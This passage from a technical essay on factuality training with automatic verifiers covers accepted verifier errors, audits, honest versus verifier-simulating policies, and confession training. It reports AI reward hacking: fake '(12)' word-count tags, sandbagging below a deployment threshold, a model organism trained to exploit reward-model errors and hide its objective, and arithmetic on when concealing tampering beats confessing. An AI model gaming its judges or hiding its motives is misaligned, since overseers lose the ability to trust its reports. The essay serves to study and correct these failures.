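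Training on questions chosen this way can produce a high and rising reward that gives little evidence of how the model handles obscure subjects, which users will also ask about. The dropped questions are worth keeping so that an auditor can later put them to the trained model and compare its answers with those it gives to questions that passed the filter.

### What the training record can't reveal

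Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that searching the logs of a training run can't, in general, find the verifier's mistakes. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training against automatic checks. They study a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, called accepted errors. The expected reward is $p_G + p_H$, where $p_G$ is the probability that the model gives a correct response and $p_H$ is the probability that it gives an accepted error. The expected reward can therefore rise while $p_G$ falls.

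Their simplest example has one question and three responses (a correct one, an accepted error and a rejected one), each with its own adjustable score. Training by exact gradient steps changes the log-odds of the accepted error against the correct response at the rate

$$(1-p)(p_H - p_G), \qquad p = p_G + p_H.$$

When the verifier accepts two responses, training raises the odds of the more common one relative to the other for as long as the model still produces rejected responses. A KL penalty would preserve the original odds between two equally rewarded answers at the exact optimum, but by this formula, training without the penalty can widen a small initial lead. The formula matters most under a contradiction-only rule, where a claim and its denial often both pass.

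Moya and colleagues find a second effect in networks with shared parameters. A change that makes correct responses more likely than rejected ones may also make the accepted errors more or less likely, depending on which features the responses share. In one simulation, the verifier accepted two thirds of the initial responses. When a tenth of those were wrong, correctness rose throughout training. When three tenths were wrong, it rose and then fell, and when half were wrong, it fell from the start, although the reward rose in all three cases.

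The impossibility results apply to anyone who has the complete training record, including every prompt, response and verdict and the model's parameters and gradients. Proposition 4.1 compares a world in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training takes the same steps and leaves the same record. A monitor that uses only the record must therefore raise its alarm equally often in both worlds. For example, a training run that used the 2020 toaster documents would leave the same record if MacMasters had really invented the toaster.

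Proposition 4.2 assumes the monitor already knows that some accepted responses are errors and only has to identify them. Even then, for any accepted response, there is some assignment of truth to the responses, consistent with the record, under which the monitor mislabels that response at least half the time. Proposition 4.3 shows that no adjustment to training based on the record alone can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct responses. The same record can fit two possible worlds in which the accepted errors and the correct responses are swapped, so an adjustment that helps in one does harm in the other. This limit applies to the KL penalty, which depends only on the models' own probabilities.

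These limits apply to guarantees that must hold whatever the truth is. Moya and colleagues point out that outside knowledge of the task can rule out some of the possible worlds, so a monitor that uses it may succeed. For example, an engineer who knows that the MacMasters story was a hoax can spot the mistake in the same log immediately.

### Correcting accepted errors with audits

An audit supplies outside knowledge directly, by establishing whether a particular accepted response is true. Moya and colleagues use audits to change the direction of training:

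$$\dot\theta = g_R - \lambda P_\perp \nabla p_H.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $g_R$ is the direction that raises acceptance fastest, $\nabla p_H$ is the direction that raises accepted errors fastest, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The projection $P_\perp$ removes the part of the correction along $g_R$, so the correction doesn't slow the growth of acceptance. Since acceptance is the sum of correct responses and accepted errors, any reduction in accepted errors from the correction comes with an equal gain in correct responses. Accepted errors decline overall if the correction outweighs the reward's push towards them, that is, if $\lambda\lVert P_\perp\nabla p_H\rVert^2$ exceeds $\nabla p_H^{\top} g_R$.

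The auditor can check a random sample of the accepted responses. If each one has a one-in-four chance of being audited, counting every error found four times gives an estimate of $\nabla p_H$ that is right on average, though noisier than a full audit would give. This works only if every accepted response has some chance of being audited. An auditor who checks only the claims that are easy to look up will miss errors in the rest, which probably include many of the verifier's mistakes.

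Moya and colleagues tested the correction on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. Each prompt gave six digits and a lookup table for replacing each digit with a pair of digits, so the correct answer had twelve digits. The verifier checked only the last two. The prompt also included a hint with the correct last pair but a mistake earlier, so a model could pass by copying the hint. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier rejects. They then ran 20 rounds of group-relative training for each of five random seeds, with 16 responses per round and no KL penalty. The results table gives average percentages on test prompts.

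| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| Verifier's reward alone | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Correction, half audited | 99.1 | 93.9 | 5.2 |
| Correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |

When trained on the verifier's reward alone, the model almost stopped solving the task and copied the hint instead. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses prevented this and took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with about 293 for full auditing. Leaving out the projection made little difference to the final result. This simpler correction took longer but still reached 98.4% correct with full auditing.

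The experiment measures correctness, not belief. But the corrected runs reached 97% after only 320 sampled responses from the same starting model, which suggests that the model could already do most of the task and that the uncorrected runs had taught it to stop giving answers it was able to produce. The conditions also favoured auditing. The auditor was always right, and nearly all the accepted errors presumably came from one habit, copying the hint, so each audited error helped to correct the rest. A retrieval-based verifier makes many unrelated mistakes, so catching the toaster hoax may not help to correct an outdated sporting record.

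The figures also show that the average $s-f$ can be misleading. Before reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted every correct response ($s=1$) and 56% of the wrong ones ($f=0.56$), so $s-f$ was 0.44. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, wrong answers die out when this value is positive, but here they took over. The equation uses one $f$ for all wrong answers, whereas in this task some wrong answers always pass and others always fail, and training selects the ones that pass. By the end, $f$ had risen to 0.99 because the model's mistakes had changed, even though the verifier had not.

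### Estimating acceptance rates by category

An auditor of a retrieval-based verifier has to sample rejected claims as well as accepted ones. Moya and colleagues can ignore the rejected ones because their verifier never rejects a correct response, but a support rule rejects many true claims. Let $\alpha$ be the share of claims that the verifier accepts, $t_A$ the share of audited accepted claims that turn out true, and $t_R$ the same share for audited rejected claims. Then

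$$s = \frac{\alpha\, t_A}{\alpha\, t_A + (1-\alpha)\, t_R}, \qquad f = \frac{\alpha\,(1-t_A)}{\alpha\,(1-t_A) + (1-\alpha)(1-t_R)}.$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of claims, and in the audit 92% of the accepted claims and 40% of the rejected ones turn out to be true. Then $s$ is about 0.95 and $f$ is about 0.55. An auditor who checked only accepted claims would find that 92% were true, but would miss that the verifier accepts more than half of the false claims.

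The estimates are most useful when the auditor makes them separately for different kinds of claim. Topic matters because misconceptions cluster in certain subjects, such as inventions and famous quotations. The auditor should also group claims by rarity, using the number of pages that mention the subject as a rough measure. Claims about facts that have changed since the documents were saved need their own category, as do negative statements under a support rule.

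Suppose the verifier again accepts 90% of claims about inventions, but only 60% of the accepted claims are true, compared with 80% of the rejected ones. Then $s$ is 0.87 and $f$ is 0.95, so in this category the reward favours the answer the model disbelieves. We can tell which of $s$ and $f$ is larger without calculating them, because $f$ exceeds $s$ exactly when the rejected claims are true more often than the accepted ones.

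An auditor who picks claims at random needs 59 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one from a category that makes up 5% of the total, and about 3,000 if the category makes up 0.1%. It is more efficient to sample suspicious categories heavily, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Rerunning the verifier with newer documents or a different search method is an easy way to find suspicious claims, because if the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong. This test misses errors that both versions share.

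The auditors also need evidence that the verifier lacks. If they use the same search engine, they will tend to repeat the verifier's mistakes and record its wrong verdicts as correct. Christiano and colleagues recommend using different people who might make different mistakes, and a small amount of extremely careful data. For factual claims, specialists working with primary sources could provide the careful data.

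Once the mistakes are listed, the auditor can test whether a model could foresee them by training a classifier to predict them from the question and the claim, without the documents, and trying it on audited claims it hasn't seen. If the classifier succeeds, the mistakes follow a pattern that the language model could learn too. Even if the classifier fails, the language model may still be able to learn the mistakes, because it can draw on far more information about the world than a classifier trained on a few hundred audits.

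The audit has to continue during training, on claims from the current version of the model. As the digit experiment shows, an initial measurement of $f$ can be far too low by the end of training, because it averages over the false claims the model made at the start.

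## Judging which policy training favours when the verifier makes no mistakes

Suppose an audit finds every question on which the verifier errs, and the developer removes them all. The honest policy and the evaluation simulator would then earn the same reward throughout training, but they will still answer some of the users' later questions differently, because many web pages are wrong. Something other than the reward must therefore determine which policy a run produces.

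### What Theorem 5.2 proves

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer labels the training snippets and gets every label right, so predicting whether the code is correct and predicting the engineer's labels are both optimal policies during training. After training, the model is given snippets whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. If it has learned to predict whether code is correct, it will flag the faults it can detect, but if it has learned to predict the engineer's labels, it will label those snippets correct.

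Theorem 5.2 generalises the example. It concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes under the conditions used in training but makes some under other conditions. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. (With learnable mistakes in training, Theorem 5.1 turns this "may" into a "must".)

The proof compares two goals that an agent could acquire. Let $D$ be its answer, $Y$ the variable in question and $E$ the answer that the evaluator takes to be correct:

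$$U = 1 \ \text{ if } \ D = \arg\max_y \Pr(Y=y \mid \mathrm{obs}), \qquad \tilde U = 1 \ \text{ if } \ D = E,$$

and each is zero otherwise. As long as the best guess about the truth is also the best guess about the verdict, the same policies maximise both. An agent that pursues $\tilde U$ everywhere therefore performs perfectly in training, even by the standard of $U$. Once the two guesses differ, it gives the evaluator's answer and earns nothing by that standard. A strategy that may output any agent with perfect training performance may output this one.

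The proof requires only that the two best guesses match in training, so the verifier doesn't have to be perfect. A verifier that reverses one verdict in five at random would meet this requirement.

Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may output either of them from any starting model. This definition assumes much of the conclusion, because it already says that the developer can't rule out the simulator. The theorem adds that even perfect feedback doesn't rule it out, but gives no probability that the simulator will emerge. The paper's abstract claims more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, but the theorem supports this only for indifferent strategies.

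Actual training methods do not always treat the two policies equally. In group-relative training, tied responses produce no update, so a model that passes on every training question would come out unchanged, whether it already reports its beliefs or predicts the verifier. In this extreme case, the starting model alone determines the result. Real models begin with many wrong answers, so training does change them, and the developer needs to know in which direction.

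### A fact that no page states

To test the arguments on each side, suppose a town's website credits its clock tower, finished in 1871, to the architect Edith Marlow, and dozens of travel pages repeat the credit. A genealogy page gives her birth year as 1869. No page puts the two dates together, but a model that has read both can infer that Marlow didn't design the tower.

The training set does not include the question of who designed it, so no reward has depended on the answer. An honest model that has drawn the inference won't name Marlow, but the evaluation simulator will, because a search would return many passages that credit her.

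The example depends on the false credit. If no page named any architect, every answer about the tower would have the same chance of acceptance, and the simulator might well give the honest one.

### The case for the simulator

Perhaps training tends to find the simplest policy that fits the data. Let $K_H$ and $K_S$ be the number of bits needed to describe the changes that would turn the starting network into an honest model and into a simulator. If each extra bit halves a policy's prior probability, and both policies fit the training data equally well, then

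$$\frac{\Pr(\text{simulator} \mid \text{data})}{\Pr(\text{honest} \mid \text{data})} = 2^{K_H - K_S}.$$

A simulator that is ten bits simpler would be about a thousand times as likely. Real training doesn't follow this formula, but the formula shows why a small difference in simplicity could matter a lot when the data don't offset it.

Christiano and colleagues worried that the simulator would be simpler than the direct translator in the SmartVault, because the translator grows more complicated as the predictor does. A language model should need much less translation, so its honest policy could be short, little more than a connection from what it believes to what it says.

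But the simulator becomes shorter too. A verifier that judges every training claim correctly accepts whatever its documents support, so "give the answer that the pages give" is enough to predict it. Nobody knows which rule is simpler inside a real network. For the clock tower, that may depend on whether the network represents what it has inferred in the same way as what it remembers. If it does, a single connection from belief to speech covers both. If not, the honest policy needs an additional connection that questions about remembered facts would never train.

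The difference in computation gives the simulator a clearer advantage on this question. Naming Marlow requires recalling one fact, while the honest answer requires recalling two dates and comparing them. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can do this easily, but one that answers at once has only a fixed amount of computation for each word. The advantage is reversed on questions where the pages about the subject are muddled, because predicting how a judging model would read eight of them probably takes more computation than recalling the answer.

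The cost argument also has a limit that follows from the definition of honesty. If the model never compares the dates, it never comes to doubt Marlow, and naming her is then an honest mistake. Cost can explain a dishonest answer only if the model has already drawn the inference, or draws it while answering, and the conclusion doesn't reach its answer. (Developers can also try to use differences in cost or simplicity, through penalties meant to disfavour the simulator.)

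The best argument for the simulator is probably that much of it exists before factuality training begins. A model pretrained on web text gets far more practice at predicting what a page about a clock tower would contain than at reporting its own conclusions. Factuality training would only need to make use of this skill. When asked about the tower, a model using it answers "Marlow" with great confidence.

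A model could also fail on this question without representing the verifier. If it repeats the statement it has read most often, it will name Marlow, just as the evaluation simulator does, and either model would mislead someone who relies on its answer about the tower. The two models would behave differently only where the verifier's verdicts depart from the most common statement, for instance because the judging model favours a certain style.

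### The case for honest reporting

The model answers without seeing the retrieved documents, so it has to estimate what they contain. When the documents are right about every training question, the chance that the verifier accepts an answer is close to the chance that the answer is true. The model's own belief is then its best estimate of both. In the earlier illustration, the small gain from predicting the verifier came entirely from popular errors, and without those errors the gain is zero.

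A separate model of the verifier would therefore take up capacity without increasing reward, so training would not push the model to build one. The SmartVault is less favourable in this respect because its reporter has access to the footage that the human judges.

This argument is weakened by the fact that pretraining has already built a predictor of web pages, so training doesn't have to. On the question about the tower, belief is also no longer the best guide to the documents, since the model remembers the credit to Marlow but has worked out that it is false. The argument explains why training doesn't push the model towards simulation, but it gives no reason to think that training pushes the model away from it.

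Another argument for honesty is that fine-tuning tends to reuse features a network already has. A model trained as an assistant usually starts out answering factual questions with what it takes to be true, and probes suggest that models represent whether a statement is true. Strengthening the connection between that representation and the model's answers may be the easiest way for training to raise the reward.

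Some evidence suggests that general lessons about honesty carry over to new subjects. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared methods on models that state things they believe to be false. The best methods were prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on generic anti-deception data. One form of this fine-tuning, which taught models to report their own deception, raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five settings outside the training data. In three of those settings, the models had previously been trained to lie. This suggests that models have something like a shared disposition towards honesty that training can strengthen, though nearly half the answers remained dishonest.

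Factuality training with a verifier that makes no mistakes may strengthen a model's tendency to report what it believes much less than anti-deception training does. Anti-deception data include cases where the model would otherwise have lied, whereas most wrong answers to ordinary factual questions come from ignorance. Correcting these errors gives the model little practice at choosing between what it believes and what others expect to hear.

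The clock tower example also shows that reuse can favour either policy. Reusing a feature that tracks the model's own conclusions would lead to the honest answer. A feature that tracks what people widely state would agree with the first on every training question but lead to "Marlow" here.

### What a reward changes inside a network

These arguments treat training as a choice between two finished policies. Some alignment researchers object that training doesn't select whichever policy would earn the most reward. The reward arrives after the model has written a response, and the update strengthens the computations that produced that response. On this view, even training with a verifier that sometimes errs can produce an honest model, if honest computations produced most of the responses it rewarded.

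Part of the objection concerns proximal policy optimization, a common method in which a learned estimate $V$ of future reward helps determine each update through the quantity $R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after a step, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. When rewards are rare, $R$ is usually zero and most updates come from the estimate, so the link between the reward rule and the final policy is less direct. Chen and colleagues use group-relative training, which has no such estimate, so this part of the objection doesn't apply to their method. The rest does, because their updates also work by making sampled responses more or less likely.

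A small model shows what follows from it. Suppose a network asserts a claim with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w_H h + w_V v,$$

where $h$ is $+1$ if the model believes the claim and $-1$ if it doesn't, and $v$ is $+1$ if it expects the pages to support the claim and $-1$ if it expects them to contradict it. The weights $w_H$ and $w_V$ determine how much each signal counts. Training changes a weight in proportion to the signal it multiplies:

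$$\dot w_H = g h, \qquad \dot w_V = g v,$$

where $g$ is positive when asserting the claim earns more reward than denying it.

On training questions where belief and pages agree, $h$ equals $v$, so both weights grow at the same rate and the gap between them stays the same. Suppose $w_H$ starts at 2 and $w_V$ at 1, and training adds 3 to each. The model's rate of correct answers on these questions, which are all the developer measures, rises from 95% to 99.99%. On the claim that Marlow designed the tower, $h$ and $v$ favour opposite answers, and the model denies the claim 73% of the time both before and after training, so it has become no more honest about the tower. If the verifier made a mistake, it would reward the answer $v$ favours over the one $h$ favours, which would lower $w_H$ and raise $w_V$.

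The gap stays constant only because the two signals are equally strong. Suppose instead that the expectation about the pages takes the values $+2$ and $-2$, and that $w_V$ starts at 0.5, so the expectation still contributes 1 to $z$. Its weight now grows twice as fast and its contribution four times as fast. By the time belief's contribution has risen from 2 to 5, the expectation's has risen from 1 to 13, and the model almost never gives the honest answer about the tower. If the belief signal were stronger, training would reinforce honesty instead.

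So the objection is right that training doesn't automatically favour the policy with the highest reward. But the developer then needs to know which signals drive the model's answers during training and how strong they are, and the reward record doesn't contain that information.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however learning shapes the model's internals, so it isn't enough for them that rewards might reinforce honest computations. They would also point to other rules that fit the same rewards, such as "be accurate on questions that are easy to check and say anything plausible on the rest". These are fair objections to anyone who claims to have solved ELK. A developer judging a particular run has a more modest task, and can reasonably accept evidence that this model is likely to be honest without proof that every model must be.

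### Confessions scored by a weak judge

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which training with a fallible judge produced honest reports. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow each answer with a confession, a report that lists the instructions the answer should have met, assesses whether it met them, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for accuracy and completeness. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

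In the most relevant experiment, the researchers deliberately used the same weak judge for the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, such as a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge caught about half of the failures at first, then fewer and fewer as training went on. Over the same period, the model admitted more of its failures in its confessions, and by the end it admitted nearly all of them.

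Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that this happens because honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. They imagine a hard programming problem on which a genuine solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the reward model, so the trick earns more reward on average. In the confession, a false denial might also succeed half the time, but an honest admission can point to the trick, and it earns more reward as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. Similarly, a judge that overlooks a 14-word sentence in a long letter can probably confirm the error when the confession points to it.

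According to the researchers, telling the truth in the confession earned more reward than lying in the weak-judge experiment. The rewards were therefore not tied, and it is no surprise that training favoured the truth. The experiment shows that a judge can be easy to fool about one kind of claim and still reward honesty about another.

Their tests outside the training data come closer to the situation in Theorem 5.2, because no reward depended on the model's behaviour in them. Across evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure appears to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed could be considerably higher. If the model had broken instructions in a fifth of cases, it would have left 22% of those violations unconfessed.

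It is also unclear how much of the improvement was in honesty. GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well before this training, and a review of its mistaken confessions at that stage found no deliberate omissions, so training may mainly have made the reports more thorough. The researchers didn't repeat the weak-judge experiment without the confession reward, so we don't know whether the confessions would have improved anyway as the model became familiar with its own trick. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data.

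In a later training run, Barak and colleagues found that confessions on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, seemed to get worse with training, although they improved on most other tests. The model learns in this test that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50%. In most of the missed cases, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline, but a judge can check a wrong answer much more easily than a motive.

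Critics of the method made this point more generally. A confession is easy to verify when it admits a specific fault, but "everything is fine" may be as hard to verify as the original answer. A model that has tampered with a measurement in a way no human would notice could report only some trivial fault. Suppose the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it and marking it wrong. The model then earns the reward 99.9% of the time if it conceals the tampering and 95% of the time if it discloses it.

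The method's supporters reply that confessing is safer because a model can rarely be certain what it will get away with, especially if the judge has more computing time. This uncertainty isn't enough, because the chance of detection also has to exceed the chance that a confession is misunderstood, and with the critics' figures it doesn't. Developers could instead change the penalties or bonuses. If an accepted confession earns 1, the penalty for detected concealment would have to exceed 49 before confessing earned more than concealing. A bonus for confessing to something serious would only have to exceed about 0.05, but it would also encourage the model to confess to things it hadn't done, unless the judge reliably rejected false confessions. If the judge could follow the model's explanation only 20% of the time, the bonus would have to be about 4.

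Developers could also plant opportunities to cheat and reward the model for admitting when it takes them. This gives honesty a clear advantage in those cases. Whether the model would also admit to tampering when nobody planted the opportunity is again a question about generalisation, and a capable model might learn to recognise the planted cases.

The clock tower example partly supports the case for confessions. If a developer asks the model whether it has any reason to doubt its answer, the model can mention that Marlow was born in 1869, which a single search would confirm. The confession lets the verifier check an inferred fact by naming the facts it rests on. But if the model's doubt rests on something diffuse, such as a resemblance between the town's website and other hoaxes it has read, the judge can't easily check it. If the model says it has no doubts, the judge learns nothing that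 would expose the error.

### A model taught to exploit its evaluator

A very different experiment shows that a model can learn to serve its evaluator as a general policy. Anthropic researchers built such a model in 2025 for an exercise in which four teams tried to uncover its hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, using Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download.

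The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 errors of reward models, the networks that score responses during training. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable, and penalise health advice that tells people to see a doctor. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting 46 of these errors, and held out another five by removing any training example in which one of them applied. They presumably used the remaining error, that reward models severely punish any admission of such flaws, in the last stage, when they trained the model to hide what it was doing.

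In the middle stage, the researchers sampled several responses to each prompt and counted how many of the applicable errors each response exploited. They then used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better-scoring response in a pair relative to the other. They tested the model on 100 prompts for each of ten errors, five from training and the five held out. The training increased exploitation of both kinds.

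The result for the held-out errors is the important one. The model had read that reward models make these errors, but no reward had ever depended on exploiting them. Forty-six separate habits wouldn't explain the increase, whereas a general rule such as "do what reward models like" would. Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal feature that was active both when the model exploited an error and when it read the documents describing them, which fits this explanation. (In the original Llama model, the same feature responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, so it isn't a pure sign of the objective.)

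Web text includes discussions of hoaxes, outdated encyclopaedia articles and the weaknesses of automatic judges. The experiment suggests that a model that has adopted the policy of satisfying the verifier could use what it learned from such text to predict verifier errors it never encountered in training.

But the experiment gives little evidence about whether a model would adopt that policy when the verifier makes no mistakes. Every successful training example rewarded the model for exploiting an error, so Theorem 5.1 applies rather than Theorem 5.2. The researchers also produced most of the sampled responses by telling the model to maximise the reward model's score and beginning its reply for it with a plan to exploit the errors. Ordinary factuality training includes nothing nearly so direct. And most of the errors concern style or content rather than truth. A model that adds chocolate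 to a soup recipe gives bad advice without necessarily asserting anything it disbelieves.

When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model to imitate the high-scoring responses, it exploited the trained errors more, but the held-out errors less, than it had after training on the documents alone. They suspect that their filter missed some examples in which a held-out error applied and the response didn't exploit it, so that imitation trained the model not to exploit those errors. Whatever the cause, two training methods that drew on the same high-scoring responses produced different behaviour on the held-out errors, so the outcome depends on both the method and the choice of examples.

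The policy also transferred poorly to errors that first appeared in the model's prompt. The researchers showed the model news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference, and then asked about an unrelated article. The Llama model was only slightly more likely to satisfy the preference when the article attributed it to a reward model rather than to someone else, such as a mathematician, and the difference was within the margin of error. In the Haiku version, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

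A direct test of the tied case would reuse parts of this design but train the model only on questions that the verifier judges correctly. Researchers would first use documents to teach the model about the verifier's errors on other questions, then ask it those questions after training. If it gave the verifier's answers while still representing them as false, training would have produced the simulator even though every reward was correct.

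## Reading the results of factuality training with retrieval-based rewards

The main published experiments on factuality training measure how often a model is wrong, how much it says and how often it declines to answer. They don't test whether the model believes its claims. Some of their results are still relevant to that question, depending largely on who or what judged the answers wrong.

Chen and colleagues report the most detailed results. They trained Qwen3-8B once with their own all-or-nothing reward and once with VeriScore, then compared both resulting models with the original. The figures are percentages.

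| Measure | Starting model | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers: claims without support | 61.9 | 40.6 | 37.5 |
| Short answers: wrong (average of PopQA and GPQA) | 60.6 | 42.3 | 27.6 |
| PopQA: wrong | 71.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 |
| GPQA: wrong | 50.0 | 41.1 | 28.3 |
| PopQA: correct when required to answer | 20.2 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| GPQA: correct when required to answer | 48.2 | 47.7 | 48.8 |
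| AlpacaEval: win rate | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

PopQA consists of short questions about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA of multiple-choice science questions written by experts. In AlpacaEval, a judging model compares answers to everyday requests with another model's answers. The paper's abstract reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers on PopQA and GPQA, but these are percentage points. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%.

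### Long answers scored by another retrieval-based verifier

When writing biographies, the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward made an average of 13.6 claims instead of 30.0. Correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, while incorrect claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. The model improved its score mainly by leaving out claims that would have failed. Leaving out a claim is different from asserting something it disbelieves, and a model would do it whether it had learned to report its beliefs or to predict the verifier.

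The version of the paper that Chen and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026 adds a theoretical result that the reward makes responses with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free responses. In practice, "error-free" has to mean accepted by the verifier, so the result also applies to false responses that the verifier accepts.

Chen and colleagues scored the long answers by using GPT-4.1 to extract claims and GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether retrieved passages supported them. This test is stricter than the training reward, which accepts anything the documents don't contradict. An invented battle in a biography could pass in training but would probably count as a hallucination in this test. The lower hallucination rate is therefore good evidence that the model didn't learn to fill its biographies with invented details that the documents don't mention.

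A better score on a retrieval-based factuality test is not evidence of honesty, because the test, like the training verifier, treats the retrieved documents as the standard of truth. If the documents repeat a popular error, the test counts the error as supported and marks down a model that denies it. In the earlier illustration, 5% of claims are on points where the documents repeat a popular error. If the evaluator has the same acceptance rates as the training verifier, it would reject 16.9% of the honest model's claims and 14.1% of the simulator's, so the simulator would appear more factual.

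Chen, Kulikov and colleagues took the useful precaution of using different judging models for training and testing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with rewards from a version of VeriScore that used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then tested it with the original VeriScore, which uses smaller models fine-tuned to extract and check claims. Average precision on six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. If the model had learned only to exploit the training judge's quirks, the gain should have been much smaller.

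But both versions search Google, so a false claim that many web pages repeat can pass in both. The researchers acknowledge that their training may have fitted the model to quirks of the verification system. They also had no humans check the results, because they estimated that this would cost about $4 per response.

*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly rewards a model for agreeing with a checker that answers from the documents alone, so it rewards agreement with the documents even when they are wrong.

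### Short questions with an answer key

PopQA and GPQA have answer keys, so a false answer counts as wrong even if most web pages repeat it. In the test, the model was told to say "I don't know" when uncertain. After training with the all-or-nothing reward, it did so on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. It got 40.2% of the PopQA questions it attempted right, compared with 22.3% before training. On GPQA, its accuracy on attempted questions was 60.9%, up from 49.4%.

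The published rates imply that the starting model abstained on about 8% of PopQA questions. Training reduced its rate of wrong answers by 44.4 percentage points and its rate of correct answers by about 2.4. On net, about 95% of the additional abstentions replaced wrong answers, compared with 78% if the model had withheld answers at random. On GPQA, the figures are about 83% and 51%. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy was about the same as before training, so the model hadn't simply forgotten the facts.

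The reward could teach the model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. *KARL* (2026) reports that a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for anything else improved accuracy on short questions but eliminated abstention. Chen and colleagues give a reward of one for abstaining as well as for a correct answer. If a group of responses contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the update favours abstaining. If it contains only correct answers and abstentions, the rewards are equal and the update changes nothing. Training therefore reinforces abstaining mostly on questions the model tends to get wrong. To do the same on new questions, the model needs some internal signal of when it is likely to be wrong.

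When the retrieved documents settle a question, a model that doubts its answer should also expect the verifier to contradict it. A model that predicts the verifier would then abstain on the same questions as a model that was trying to admit ignorance.

GPQA may be more informative because its questions are designed to be "Google-proof", so a search will often find nothing that contradicts a wrong answer. A model that predicted this would gain little by abstaining, yet the trained model abstained mostly where it would have been wrong. This suggests that it relied on its own uncertainty rather than predicting what the search would find. But the test prompt asked the model to rely on its uncertainty, and a model that predicts the verifier only crudely might treat all uncertainty as a sign that the verifier will object.

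The model trained with VeriScore also abstained more. It answered 43.6% of PopQA questions incorrectly and could get only about 20% right when required to answer, so it must have abstained on roughly a third. If Chen and colleagues gave a bare "I don't know" no reward, as the original VeriScore does, a model that maximized expected reward would have guessed on these questions. Perhaps training on long answers made the model more cautious in general, including in short answers. The effect was much weaker in the four-billion-parameter model, whose rate of wrong answers on PopQA fell only from 82.2% to 73.0%.

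An answer key could distinguish the honest policy from the simulator on questions where the web is wrong and the model's own belief is correct. Such questions are probably too rare to affect the overall score much. If they made up one PopQA question in 400, switching from the honest policy to the simulator would lower accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points, less than the 0.4-point change Chen and colleagues measured when they required the model to answer. Their result makes it unlikely that the model adopted popular errors on a large scale, but researchers would have to score those questions separately to detect a smaller change.

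### Reward gaming through the choice of content

With VeriScore as the reward, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 54.7% to 42.2%. Chen and colleagues found that the model had learned to add true but irrelevant facts and to replace informative details with trivially true general statements. A variant that counted uncontradicted claims instead of supported ones also led the model towards less relevant facts. When they replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a rating from 0 to 10, the model exploited the judge's preference for certain styles.

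The paper's own reward encouraged very short answers under a weak KL penalty, but these answers probably came from the smaller model. The main run on the eight-billion-parameter model used the same penalty of 0.001, and its AlpacaEval score hardly fell.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measured what each term in their reward contributed. The last column of the table below gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the starting model's.

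| Terms in the reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, detail weight 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, detail weight 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

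The model with the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims gave the answers that GPT-4o rated lowest. It padded them with general facts that had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for relevance largely fixed this, and the researchers chose the version rewarded for precision and relevance as their main model. The padding returned when the reward for detail had a large enough weight.

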